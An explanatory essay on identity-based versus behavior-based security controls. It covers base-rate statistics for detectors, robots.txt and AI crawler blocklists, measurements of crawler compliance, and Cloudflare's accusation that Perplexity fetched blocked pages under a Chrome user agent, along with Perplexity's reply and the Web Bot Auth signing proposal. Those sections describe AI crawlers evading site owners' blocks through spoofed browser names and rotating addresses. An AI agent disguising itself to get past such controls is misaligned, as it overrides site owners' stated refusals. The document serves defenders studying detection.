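# Declared identity and observed behavior as bases for AI safety controls

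## What declared identity and observed behavior each tell a defender

Companies that run AI models, websites or cloud computing services need to keep out harmful users and programs without turning everyone else away. Their controls fall into two broad kinds. Identity-based controls act on who or what a party says it is, such as the name that a web crawler (a program that collects web pages) sends with its requests, the documents a customer uploads, or the label on a model. Behavior-based controls act on what the party does, such as how fast its requests arrive, what they contain, or how a mouse moves across a page. Computer security researchers have studied the consequences of this distinction since the 1980s.

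Airports use both kinds of control, one after the other. According to the TSA (2023), which runs US airport checkpoints, an officer first confirms that the traveler matches an identity document, and the traveler then goes on to security screening. Someone with a valid passport can have a knife in their bag, and the scanner detects the knife whoever owns the bag. Google made the same comparison when it announced that certified Android phones would require apps to come from developers who had proved who they were. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) wrote that Google would confirm the developer's identity but would not review the app's content. Airport screening resembles a behavioral control in that its result does not depend on the traveler's identity, although a bag's contents are not quite behavior.

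### Claims, verified identities and behavior

Three things a defender might know about a party are easily confused. A *declared identity* is what a party says it is, before anyone has checked. A *verified identity* is a declared identity with evidence behind it, such as a cryptographic signature, a government document or a business registration. *Observed behavior* is whatever the party does that the defender can record.

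In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) warn against trusting a program by its file name alone, because an attacker can give a malicious file the same name as a common harmless one. A user agent, the text a program sends to identify itself to a website, is just as easy to fake. A publisher's digital signature is far better evidence of identity, since it ties the file to whoever holds the publisher's secret key and exposes any later tampering. But it doesn't show what the program will do when it runs. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that a rule trusting everything from a verified publisher will also allow that publisher's old versions to run, including those with known security holes.

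A verified party can do harm deliberately as well as through carelessness. Among the intrusions a defender has to worry about, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) lists attackers who have stolen a legitimate user's password and insiders who abuse their own privileges. An identity check gives the wrong result when the password is stolen, but an insider can do harm even when the result is correct.

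Verification does provide accountability. Frey's case for the Android rule is mostly about repeat offenders. When Google takes down a harmful app, an anonymous developer can quickly release another, whereas a verified developer first has to find a new identity. This is a good argument that verification hinders repeat offenses, but a weaker one that it prevents first offenses. Frey also reports that Google found over 50 times more malware from apps "sideloaded" from the internet (installed without an app store) than from apps on Google Play, where developers have had to verify themselves since 2023. This comparison is limited evidence for identity checks because Google also reviews the apps in its own store, and Frey gives no figures from before and after 2023 that would separate the two effects.

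Observed behavior can also mislead a defender. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) gives the example of a person who mistypes a computer's address and tries to connect to a system they have no permission to use. The log records an unauthorized attempt, although the person meant no harm. An intruder with a stolen password, meanwhile, might log in, open a few documents and log out, leaving the same record the account's owner would have left. A behavioral control can't detect a hostile party until that party does something harmful, or something that tends to come before harm, such as scanning a network for weak points.

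### Allowlists and blocklists

The simplest way to act on an identity is to keep a list. A *blocklist* admits everyone except the parties it names, while an *allowlist* admits only the parties it names. Sedgewick and colleagues, who use the older words "blacklist" and "whitelist", define a blacklist as a list of entities "previously determined" to be associated with malicious activity. A blocklist therefore cannot keep a party out until somebody has caught it, worked out what to call it and added the name. Where new names are easy to get, a listed party can evade the blocklist at any time by picking a new one.

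An allowlist avoids this problem by blocking every program that isn't on it. Sedgewick and colleagues judge that it can be significantly more effective than conventional antivirus software against previously unseen malware. However, it also blocks harmless programs that haven't been added yet, such as the fixed version of a program released as a security update. Keeping the list current takes dedicated staff, so they consider the method generally infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management. They recommend that larger organizations start with a trial in which the software logs everything that runs, including programs missing from the list, but blocks nothing.

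Google's rule amounts to an allowlist of developers for certified Android devices. It took effect on September 30, 2026 at participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google will begin extending it to all countries in January 2027. Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*), so the rule excludes very little by that measure. But the developers it excludes are not a random sample. The developers of NewPipe, a popular open-source app for watching YouTube without ads, refuse to register (Mehta, 2026, *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*). F-Droid, a nonprofit that distributes only free and open-source apps, warned that the rule could shut it down and threaten thousands of apps (TechRepublic, *Open-Source Android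 Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*).

F-Droid's complaint is worth taking seriously because F-Droid does check its apps. It reviews them for advertisements and trackers, and it assures users that each app comes from its published source code without tampering. heise online's *F-Droid* explains that the developer's real identity is irrelevant to that assurance. An app by an anonymous author could pass F-Droid's checks and fail Google's, while a harmful app from a verified developer could do the reverse.

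Google deliberately allows some exceptions to the rule. Students and hobbyists can skip the government ID check if they share an app with no more than 50 devices, Pogorelec reports, and experienced users can install unregistered apps at their own risk through an "advanced flow". Google's *Android developer verification* also permits installation through ADB, a tool that developers use to control a phone from a computer. The 50-device cap is the cleverest exception because it limits how many devices a dishonest student can reach, so Google does not have to decide whether each student is honest.

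Sedgewick and colleagues also describe a "graylist" of entities that nobody has yet established as harmless or malicious. The defender needs more information before moving them to one of the other lists, and one obvious source is their behavior.

### Signatures and anomalies

Defenders make lists of behavior too. In intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins and misuse, a *signature* is a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. One example from NIST is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe". The detection software compares each event with its signatures and raises an alarm when one matches. This is fast and works well on known threats, but if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", a signature for the old name no longer matches.

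A set of signatures is therefore a blocklist of behaviors, and it misses behaviors that aren't on the list. Broader signatures cover more variants but, as Axelsson notes, also match more harmless activity. He discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which signature-based detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them.

Denning (1987) proposed a way to detect attacks without a description of them. She hypothesized that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records, the logs of who did what. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each subject, such as a user, normally uses particular objects, such as files or programs, and uses rules to pick out departures from that profile. This method, called *anomaly detection*, can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, provided the attack looks unusual.

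Anomaly detection resembles an allowlist built from past behavior, and both can wrongly flag or block harmless activity that is unfamiliar. NIST describes a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the software built its profile of normal activity during the other weeks, the job will probably set off an alarm. If the software keeps updating its profile, an attacker can also start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly enough that it becomes part of what counts as normal.

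Anomaly detection still depends on declared identity. The software needs an account name to select the profile of past behavior that it compares with new activity. The name is useful even if nobody has verified the person typing it, because the defender can test the claim against that profile. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password is compared with the account's owner, and has to behave like the owner to stay unnoticed.

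### The base-rate problem

The person reading a detector's flags wants to know what share of them are right. That share depends on three numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and the *base rate* is the share of harmful cases in the whole population under screening. People are bad at guessing the share of correct flags from the detector's test results. Axelsson applied this familiar statistical point to computer security, and the results were discouraging.

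Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 99 of the malicious accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the 10,098 flags are correct. A provider that suspended every flagged account would suspend about 100 harmless accounts for each malicious one.

Overall accuracy is no help as a measure here. A "detector" that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these accounts correctly.

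Now suppose that identity information narrows the search to 10,000 accounts, say those with no business registration, and that this group includes all 100 malicious accounts. The same detector again flags 99 of them, but it also flags 1% of the group's 9,900 harmless accounts, which is another 99. Half the flags are now correct, even though the detector hasn't improved. To get the same result across the full million accounts, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000. At ten minutes of human review per flag, the review time drops from almost 1,700 hours to 33.

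The general rule behind this follows from Bayes' theorem. Write M for a malicious account, H for a harmless one and F for a flag. The probability that a flagged account is malicious is P(M) × P(F | M) / P(F), where P(F | M) means the probability of a flag given a malicious account. The probability that it is harmless is P(H) × P(F | H) / P(F). Divide one by the other and P(F) cancels:

P(M | F) / P(H | F) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(F | M) / P(F | H)]

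Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds that an account is malicious before the detector runs, and a defender can use identity information to set them. The likelihood ratio, which can come from observed behavior, is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. Across the full million accounts, the prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999, and multiplying by 99 gives 1 to 101. In the narrower group, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 99 gives even odds.

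Axelsson's own scenario was harsher: a small site whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day and which suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false positive rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. If it caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. He therefore concluded that detectors are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognize attacks. He assumed the intrusion counts, but the conclusion holds as long as attacks are rare. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared, including all the anomaly detectors, had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high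 for his scenario.

An alarm that is right half the time may not be good enough either. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he turned to studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. Someone whose whole job is reviewing flagged accounts will presumably tolerate more false alarms than an operator who has a plant to run, but that tolerance must have a limit.

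One response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. Under the odds formula, if a second flag were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 99 again, raising them for the full million from 1:101 to almost even without any identity information. But independence is a strong assumption, because a harmless account flagged for something odd that its owner does every day will be flagged again tomorrow.

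### When the two signals do not combine so neatly

The narrowed search relied on all 100 malicious accounts being among the 10,000. That assumption fails once attackers can buy or forge an identity. Suppose 60 of the 100 acquire convincing business registrations and are no longer screened, while the screened group stays at 10,000 accounts. The detector now flags about 40 malicious accounts and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of correct flags falls from a half to 28%. The larger loss is the 60 malicious accounts that nobody checks. The detection rate across the whole service falls from 99% to about 40%, and the provider can't see this drop from the flags because they don't include the missed accounts.

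Once attackers learn which accounts escape scrutiny, they have a reason to seek access to them. A policy of trusting verified accounts may therefore make the provider's original estimate of their risk inaccurate. It is safer to treat a verified identity as making malice less likely but still possible. In practice, the provider would keep screening verified accounts but require stronger behavioral evidence before acting against them.

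The signals can also overlap. The calculation applied the whole population's 1% false positive rate to the narrower group, which is valid only if harmless accounts in the group behave like harmless accounts elsewhere. Accounts without a business registration might belong disproportionately to hobbyists and students who work at unusual hours and try unusual things, which an anomaly detector would flag. If the false positive rate in the group were 10%, the detector would flag 99 malicious accounts and 990 harmless ones, so only 1 flag in 11 would be right. The odds formula still holds, but the provider has to measure the likelihood ratio within the group it is screening.

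Identity can change what a behavior means, too. Repeated attempts to break into a computer are alarming from an unknown account but routine for a professional security tester, which is one reason AI companies have begun to offer verified access tiers. For a verified tester, the likelihood ratio of that behavior may be close to 1, in which case a flag gives the provider almost no evidence of misuse. If someone steals the tester's account, the thief's attempts will look routine as well.

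## Robots.txt and lists of named AI crawlers

A website's owner can ask particular crawlers to stay away by naming them in a plain text file called robots.txt. The method relies entirely on declared identity, because each crawler is supposed to look in the file for the name its operator chose and follow the rules listed there. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994 to reduce the load that crawlers put on servers. Many owners now use it to keep AI companies from collecting their pages.

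### How a crawler reads the file

Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, turned the convention into a formal internet standard in 2022. A complete file can be as short as four lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. Before requesting any page, it should download robots.txt from the top level of the site and look for a group of rules under its own name. In this example, that group contains "Disallow: /". A rule covers every path that begins with the one it gives, and every path on a site begins with a slash, so GPTBot should not request any pages. Other crawlers have no group under their own names, so they follow the group marked with an asterisk, which allows them to read everything except the drafts folder.

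A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If the owner relaxed GPTBot's rule to "Disallow: /images/", GPTBot could read the drafts that every other crawler has to skip. When two rules in a group cover the same page, the crawler follows the longer one, so adding "Allow: /drafts/finished/" would reopen that folder. A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may read the whole site, but if the server is failing, it must assume it may read nothing.

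A crawler can skip this procedure. Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization", and they warn that listing a folder in the file makes the folder's existence public.

### Enforcing the same name with a firewall

The user agent that a crawler sends with every request normally contains the name the crawler looks for in robots.txt. A firewall rule can search each request for "GPTBot" and return an error, usually "403 Forbidden", instead of the page. Site owners can write such rules on their own servers or leave them to a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that handles traffic for many sites. These rules can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt, but they still fail if the crawler changes the name it sends.

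*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how much a site's response depends on the name a crawler declares. In October 2026, the researchers requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the user agent. When the user agent named an AI crawler, between 18% and 28% of sites, depending on the crawler, refused a page that they served when it named Chrome. The share was 0.5% for Firefox and 5.7% for an unknown research bot. In a smaller comparison, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same program used Chrome's name.

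Robots.txt poorly predicted these refusals. Some AI crawlers fetch a page only when a user asks a chatbot about it. Of the refusals these crawlers received, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not ban them, and 62% of the sites that did ban such a crawler in robots.txt still served it.

Some of these refusals were correct. Chen and colleagues sent requests under AI companies' names from networks that don't belong to those companies, so firewalls that blocked them were blocking an impostor. They also asked Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of them and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out. Sites blocked it on only 2%. So on most of these pages, the site was in effect using the network address to verify the crawler's identity.

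That works for a company that publishes its addresses, but not for a student running a script. Sites refused python-requests, the name a common programming library sends by default, about as often as they refused the AI crawlers (23%). Cryptographically signed requests would let small operators prove who they are too. For now, their easiest way in is to claim to be a browser, so the rule penalizes people who label their programs truthfully.

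### The Duke University experiment

The most detailed test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt comes from Duke University. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days. The visitors included 130 self-declared bots and many anonymous ones. On one busy site, the researchers also tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first, the site's usual version, closed only three minor parts of the site. The second set a "crawl delay" of 30 seconds between pages, an instruction that many sites use although it isn't in the standard. The third limited crawlers to a single folder, and the fourth banned them from every page. At the university's request, eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, kept their usual access under the third and fourth versions.

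Kim and colleagues gave each crawler a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. For the crawl delay, they measured the gaps between a visitor's successive requests and took the share that lasted at least 30 seconds. A crawler that waited 10, 40 and 50 seconds would score 2/3. For the rule that allowed access to only one folder, the ratio was the share of requests that went to that folder or to robots.txt. For the full ban, it was the share of requests that went to robots.txt, which crawlers may always read.

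| | 30-second delay | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

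The averages give more weight to busier crawlers. Headless browsers run without a visible window, often under the control of a scraping script.

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter. The averages fit that conclusion, but individual crawlers varied much more. During the full ban, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested nothing except robots.txt, and both changes from earlier behavior were far too large to be chance. PerplexityBot's behavior did not measurably change under the ban. OpenAI's two crawlers complied much more under the full ban than under the milder one-folder rule, the opposite of the general pattern.

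The crawl-delay ratio probably overstates compliance, because a visitor that made a single request had no gaps to measure and counted as fully compliant. Many crawlers were also already slow. Amazonbot scored 0.973, which was statistically indistinguishable from its score before the delay rule was introduced. Slack's image fetcher scored 0.98 without ever downloading robots.txt, and later requested forbidden pages under both stricter versions of the file.

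The ratio for the full ban depends partly on how often a crawler checks the file. Suppose two crawlers each take one forbidden page. If one has downloaded robots.txt nine times and the other once, they score 0.9 and 0.5 for the same violation. Kim and colleagues also dropped any bot with fewer than five requests under any version, so a crawler that read the ban and never returned could be missing from the results.

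The averages may also include exempt crawlers, which had permission to access the site. Kim and colleagues list five search-engine crawlers with individual ratios of 0.363 or more under the ban, but report only 0.186 for search-engine crawlers as a group. Other crawlers in the group must have lowered its ratio, most likely the exempt ones. Without search-engine crawlers, the averages are roughly 0.54 for the crawl delay, 0.29 for the single-folder rule and 0.32 for the ban. Compliance is still highest for the crawl delay, but it is no longer lower for the ban than for the folder rule.

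These results come from one site at one institution, which tried the versions of robots.txt one after another, so a crawler that changed its behavior for an unrelated reason would seem to be reacting to the file. A smaller test elsewhere found a similar split. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) put up two websites that banned AI crawlers. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted and seven obeyed the ban. Bytespider downloaded robots.txt but ignored it. Compliance was much lower among 23 crawlers run by outside developers for apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one fetched robots.txt and obeyed it, and 20 never fetched it.

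Many bots at Duke also did not fetch robots.txt (9 of 34 during the crawl-delay test and 15 of 47 in each of the stricter tests). On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week. A site owner who adds a crawler's name to the file may therefore wait a long time before even a cooperative crawler reads the change.

### False names and missing names

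Impostors may account for some of the apparent disobedience. Kim and colleagues noticed that most well-known crawlers send almost all their requests from a single network. Google's network, for example, supplied 99.62% of the requests under the name Googlebot. The researchers treated a name as possibly spoofed if at least 90% of its requests came from one network and a few came from elsewhere, and they flagged 18 bots. The suspicious requests were few, with 33 of 9,103 for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The institution already filtered out many likely impostors, so the true rate of attempts was presumably higher.

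This test also produces false positives. It flagged AhrefsBot, which belongs to the marketing-software company Ahrefs, even though the "suspicious" network was registered under Ahrefs's own name.

Newer figures from a single small site also suggest that impostors rarely use the best-known crawler names. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) counted requests that the site's network provider could not verify and that came from outside the named crawler's known networks. These made up 0.4% of requests under the name GPTBot, 0.7% for ClaudeBot and 1.4% for Googlebot. The figure was 99.1% for Perplexity-User, but the provider had not verified any requests under that name, so an incomplete list of networks is at least as likely an explanation as widespread impersonation.

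A crawler's operator can avoid a blocklist more simply by using a browser's name, and Perplexity has faced accusations of doing this since 2024. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect it. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visiting program different details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked chatbots about these people and companies and used the details in the answers to identify which program had supplied the page. They required at least two matching details to guard against lucky guesses.

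Many of the 18 chatbots tested had used pages fetched under ordinary browser names, and some rotated through several such names. Others repeated details that the sites had shown only to a search engine's crawler. Blocking every crawler that the chatbot's company had declared would not have prevented either kind of access. Banning all crawlers in robots.txt, or even taking the site offline, did little once a search engine or the chatbot's company had stored the page.

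### Keeping the list current

Even a crawler that uses its real name gets past a blocklist if nobody has added it. For *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a study of how news sites treat AI crawlers, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compiled crawler names from four sources: an industry catalog called Dark Visitors, Cloudflare's traffic data, the list that Liu and colleagues had used, and a public repository called ai.robots.txt. After checking the results by hand, they had 63 names, compared with 24 in Liu and colleagues' study.

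Few site owners will repeat that exercise every few months. Among reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% banned at least one AI crawler in 2025, and the average file mentioned 15.5 of the 63. Even the three strictest sites banned only 54. Owners also tend to act only after a problem appears. In July 2024, a month after press reports that PerplexityBot was ignoring robots.txt, 26 news sites tightened their rules to ban it completely, although a ban in robots.txt does not stop a crawler that ignores the file.

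Crawler operators don't always supply accurate names either. Meta's documentation listed its AI assistant's crawler as Meta-ExternalFetcher, but when Liu and colleagues had the assistant visit their site, the crawler used two other names, so a site owner who relied on the documentation would have put the wrong name in robots.txt.

Letting another company maintain the list saves work but makes it harder to know what is on it. Cloudflare offered a one-click option to block AI bots but did not publish which bots it covered, so Liu and colleagues tested it by sending requests to their own site under about 600 user-agent names. They found that it blocked 17 AI user agents.

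### Who can and does use these lists

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals. Over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about the file and had their own websites, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

Many artists could not have edited robots.txt anyway. The same researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that over 78% used one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file directly, and none of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace had a simple button for banning AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had switched it on. Carbonmade banned two AI crawlers by default, so all of its artists had a ban. For people without technical help, whether their site bans AI crawlers seems to depend more on the host's default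 than on their own preference.

On October 7, 2026, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues read the robots.txt files of companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). Of 569 sites with a usable result, 467 (82.1%) named no AI crawler. Eighteen (3.2%) blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and three (0.5%) blocked one that gathers pages for AI search.

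All four authors founded Elementera AI, which paid for the study and sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers. Its business benefits from a finding that almost no sites block AI search. The counts are probably sound, since the authors fixed their method in advance and released the data for each site. But they removed the sites' names, so outsiders can repeat the calculations but can't check the original files. The sample is also a poor guide to the wider web, because young software companies usually want to be found, whereas newspapers have articles to protect.

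### The case for naming crawlers

Despite these failures, robots.txt is easy to set up. A site owner can write four lines in a minute, without buying software or examining anyone's behavior, and the file doesn't slow down human visitors. It is also public, so a crawler's operator can see exactly what the owner has asked for, and researchers can check whether the crawler complied. Firewall rules are much harder to inspect from outside.

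The file also lets an owner distinguish between uses of the same page. OpenAI has separate crawlers for training and search, so a site can ban GPTBot, the training crawler, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Google uses Googlebot to collect pages for both search and AI training. A firewall can only admit or block Googlebot, but in robots.txt the owner can ban "Google-Extended", a name that no crawler uses, to tell Google not to train AI on the pages Googlebot collects. Google decides what that request covers, so the owner relies on its good faith.

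A robots.txt ban can give a publisher something to trade with an AI company, but only if the company's crawler would otherwise obey it. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

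## Perplexity's undeclared crawlers and the move to signed bot identities

Perplexity runs an "answer engine", a chatbot that answers questions by reading and summarizing web pages. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the company of disguising some of its visits to websites as those of an ordinary browser, in a blog post by Corral, Singhal and colleagues titled *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. This was more serious than an accusation of ignoring robots.txt, because the sites had also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers with firewall rules.

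### Cloudflare's investigation

Cloudflare began investigating after customers complained that Perplexity still had their content. These customers had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and written firewall rules against both of its declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They could see the rules working, and Corral and colleagues confirmed that the firewall was blocking both crawlers on the pages in question. Perplexity might have found the content elsewhere, such as in a search engine's copy, or visited under another name.

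Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover. Each domain's robots.txt file banned all bots from every page, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity's answer included details of their content. Search engines had no copies, so some program must have visited the sites.

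When a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Corral and colleagues found requests from another program that was probably fetching the pages instead. Its user agent identified it as Chrome on a Mac. It rotated through network addresses outside the ranges Perplexity publishes and sometimes switched to a different network. When Cloudflare blocked this program too, Perplexity still tried to answer from other websites, but its answers were vaguer and lacked details from the original pages. This change is probably the best evidence in the investigation because it connects the disguised requests to what Perplexity told its users.

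Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity sent 20 to 25 million requests a day under its declared name, Perplexity-User, and another 3 to 6 million a day from an undeclared crawler, spread over tens of thousands of domains. If both figures are right, Perplexity sent between 11% and 23% of these requests under a false name.

The undeclared requests were hard to count because millions of real people also use Chrome on a Mac. Corral and colleagues write only that they fingerprinted the crawler using machine learning and network signals. Fingerprinting usually starts with requests whose source the defender knows, which here could have been the visits to the test sites. The defender records technical traits of those requests, such as the networks they come from and the way the program opens an encrypted connection. A classifier then looks for the same combination of traits in other traffic. Cloudflare's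 existing detector had scored the undeclared visits as automated, and the visitor couldn't pass the challenges that Cloudflare uses to tell people from programs. This evidence makes it almost certain that a program sent the requests, but it doesn't establish whose program it was.

By contrast, ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, stopped in the same test after reading robots.txt. It also stopped when Corral and colleagues removed the ban from robots.txt and had the firewall return a block page instead. No other visitor appeared afterwards under a different name.

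Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added the fingerprint to the rule that its customers, including those on the free plan, use to block AI crawlers.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) made two arguments, one about principle and one about the facts. The first was that fetching a page for a user is not crawling. A crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anybody has asked for them. Perplexity's assistant fetches a page because a user has asked a question that needs it, such as one about the latest reviews of a new restaurant. It uses the page to answer that question and does not store it or train on it.

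Seen this way, the assistant is more like a browser than a search engine's crawler. The user could have opened the page themselves, and the site would have served it. Perplexity pointed out that Google's "user-triggered fetchers" also put a user's request ahead of robots.txt. It argued that if websites may treat every automated tool that serves a user as suspect, email clients and browsers are suspect too. When sites block assistants, people who use one to research a medical condition or compare products lose access to pages because of the software they chose.

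Perplexity's factual argument was that Cloudflare had counted another company's traffic. It said that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers that customers' programs can control, and that Perplexity's own share was under 45,000 a day, for "highly specialized tasks". It also said that Cloudflare had concealed its methods, declined to answer questions about them and published a diagram that looked nothing like Perplexity's real system. It suggested that Cloudflare might just have wanted publicity.

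The argument from principle is a good one for robots.txt. It also fits Cloudflare's experiment, in which someone asked about each site before the visit. The experiment therefore caught Perplexity fetching pages on request, but it can't show that Perplexity was also collecting them in bulk under a false name. However, the site owners who complained had specifically blocked Perplexity-User, the crawler that fetches pages for users, so they had considered that kind of visit and refused it. A user's request may be a reason for a site to serve the page, but it doesn't explain why the next visitor identified itself as Chrome. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity defended bypassing robots.txt and did not deny it. Daring Fireball (2025), a technology blog, contrasted Perplexity's explanation of how assistants work with Cloudflare's finding that ChatGPT, also an assistant, had stopped when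 told to.

### How far the evidence goes

The BrowserBase argument weakens Cloudflare's volume estimate much more than it weakens the experiment. If Perplexity's figure is right, its requests made up at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. Such a large error is possible because customers who rent browsers from the same company share its software and networks. A fingerprint built from those traits might correctly identify the rented browser but not the customer using it.

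Outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Cloudflare didn't publish its logs, a list of the traits it used, the classifier's error rate or the number of test domains. Perplexity published no records of its BrowserBase use to support the figure of 45,000.

Even so, the results on the test domains are fairly strong evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity admitted to using a third party's browsers, and if those browsers made the visits, they did so to help Perplexity answer a question. There is only weak evidence of how often Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had blocked it.

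Cloudflare had a financial interest in the dispute. It sells bot detection, and the post accusing Perplexity also named the Cloudflare products that would protect readers. It also runs a marketplace in which websites can charge for crawls, according to ITdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots*. Crawlers that pass for people avoid those charges. Cloudflare's interest doesn't make its findings false, but it is a reason to want to see the logs. Perplexity also had an obvious interest in denying the findings.

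### How a bot signs its requests

Websites have mostly recognized bots by user agent and network address, and both proved unreliable in this dispute. Anyone can copy a user agent. An address in a rented data center belongs to the network's owner, even when one of its many tenants runs the bot. *Web Bot Auth* is a proposed standard that lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the current version.

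The bot's operator first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the private key can produce one. The operator doesn't need to register with the websites its bot will visit.

For each request, the bot uses its private key to sign a short text, following a general standard for signing web requests called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). It then adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with the request:

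| Header | Contents |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the operator's public keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the signature covers, its creation and expiry times, and an identifier for the key |
| Signature | The signature itself |

Suppose a bot from bot.example requests a page from restaurant.example. The bot signs text that includes the name restaurant.example, the address in Signature-Agent and the two times. The restaurant's server reads that address, downloads the public keys from bot.example (or uses a saved copy), picks the one with the matching identifier and checks the signature. If an impostor copies the Signature-Agent header but signs with a different key, the check fails. Meunier and Major call an address that the site hasn't checked "a claim rather than an identity" and forbid sites to base any policy on it. Once the check succeeds, the site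 can allow, block or slow down bot.example's bot by name.

A content delivery network can check bots' signatures for its customers. This saves small sites work, and the network can use one saved copy of a key for many of them.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major note that it doesn't establish who runs the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether the site has permitted the visit. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognize their bots.

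The proof also has technical limits. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who sees it can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours, and an operator can also have the signature cover the particular page. Stolen keys are a bigger problem. The operator can delete the public key from its file, but each site keeps accepting the thief's signatures until its saved copy of the file expires, and the protocol has no faster way to cancel a key.

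The main limitation of Web Bot Auth in a case like Perplexity's is that signing is voluntary. A site could have used it to confirm that a request from Perplexity-User was genuine, but the crawler that called itself Chrome would have sent no signature, like people using Chrome. Refusing every unsigned request would turn away nearly all of a site's human readers, so the site still needs behavioral evidence to find bots among its unsigned visitors, such as evidence from the continuous monitoring of mouse movements that Cloudflare now sells.

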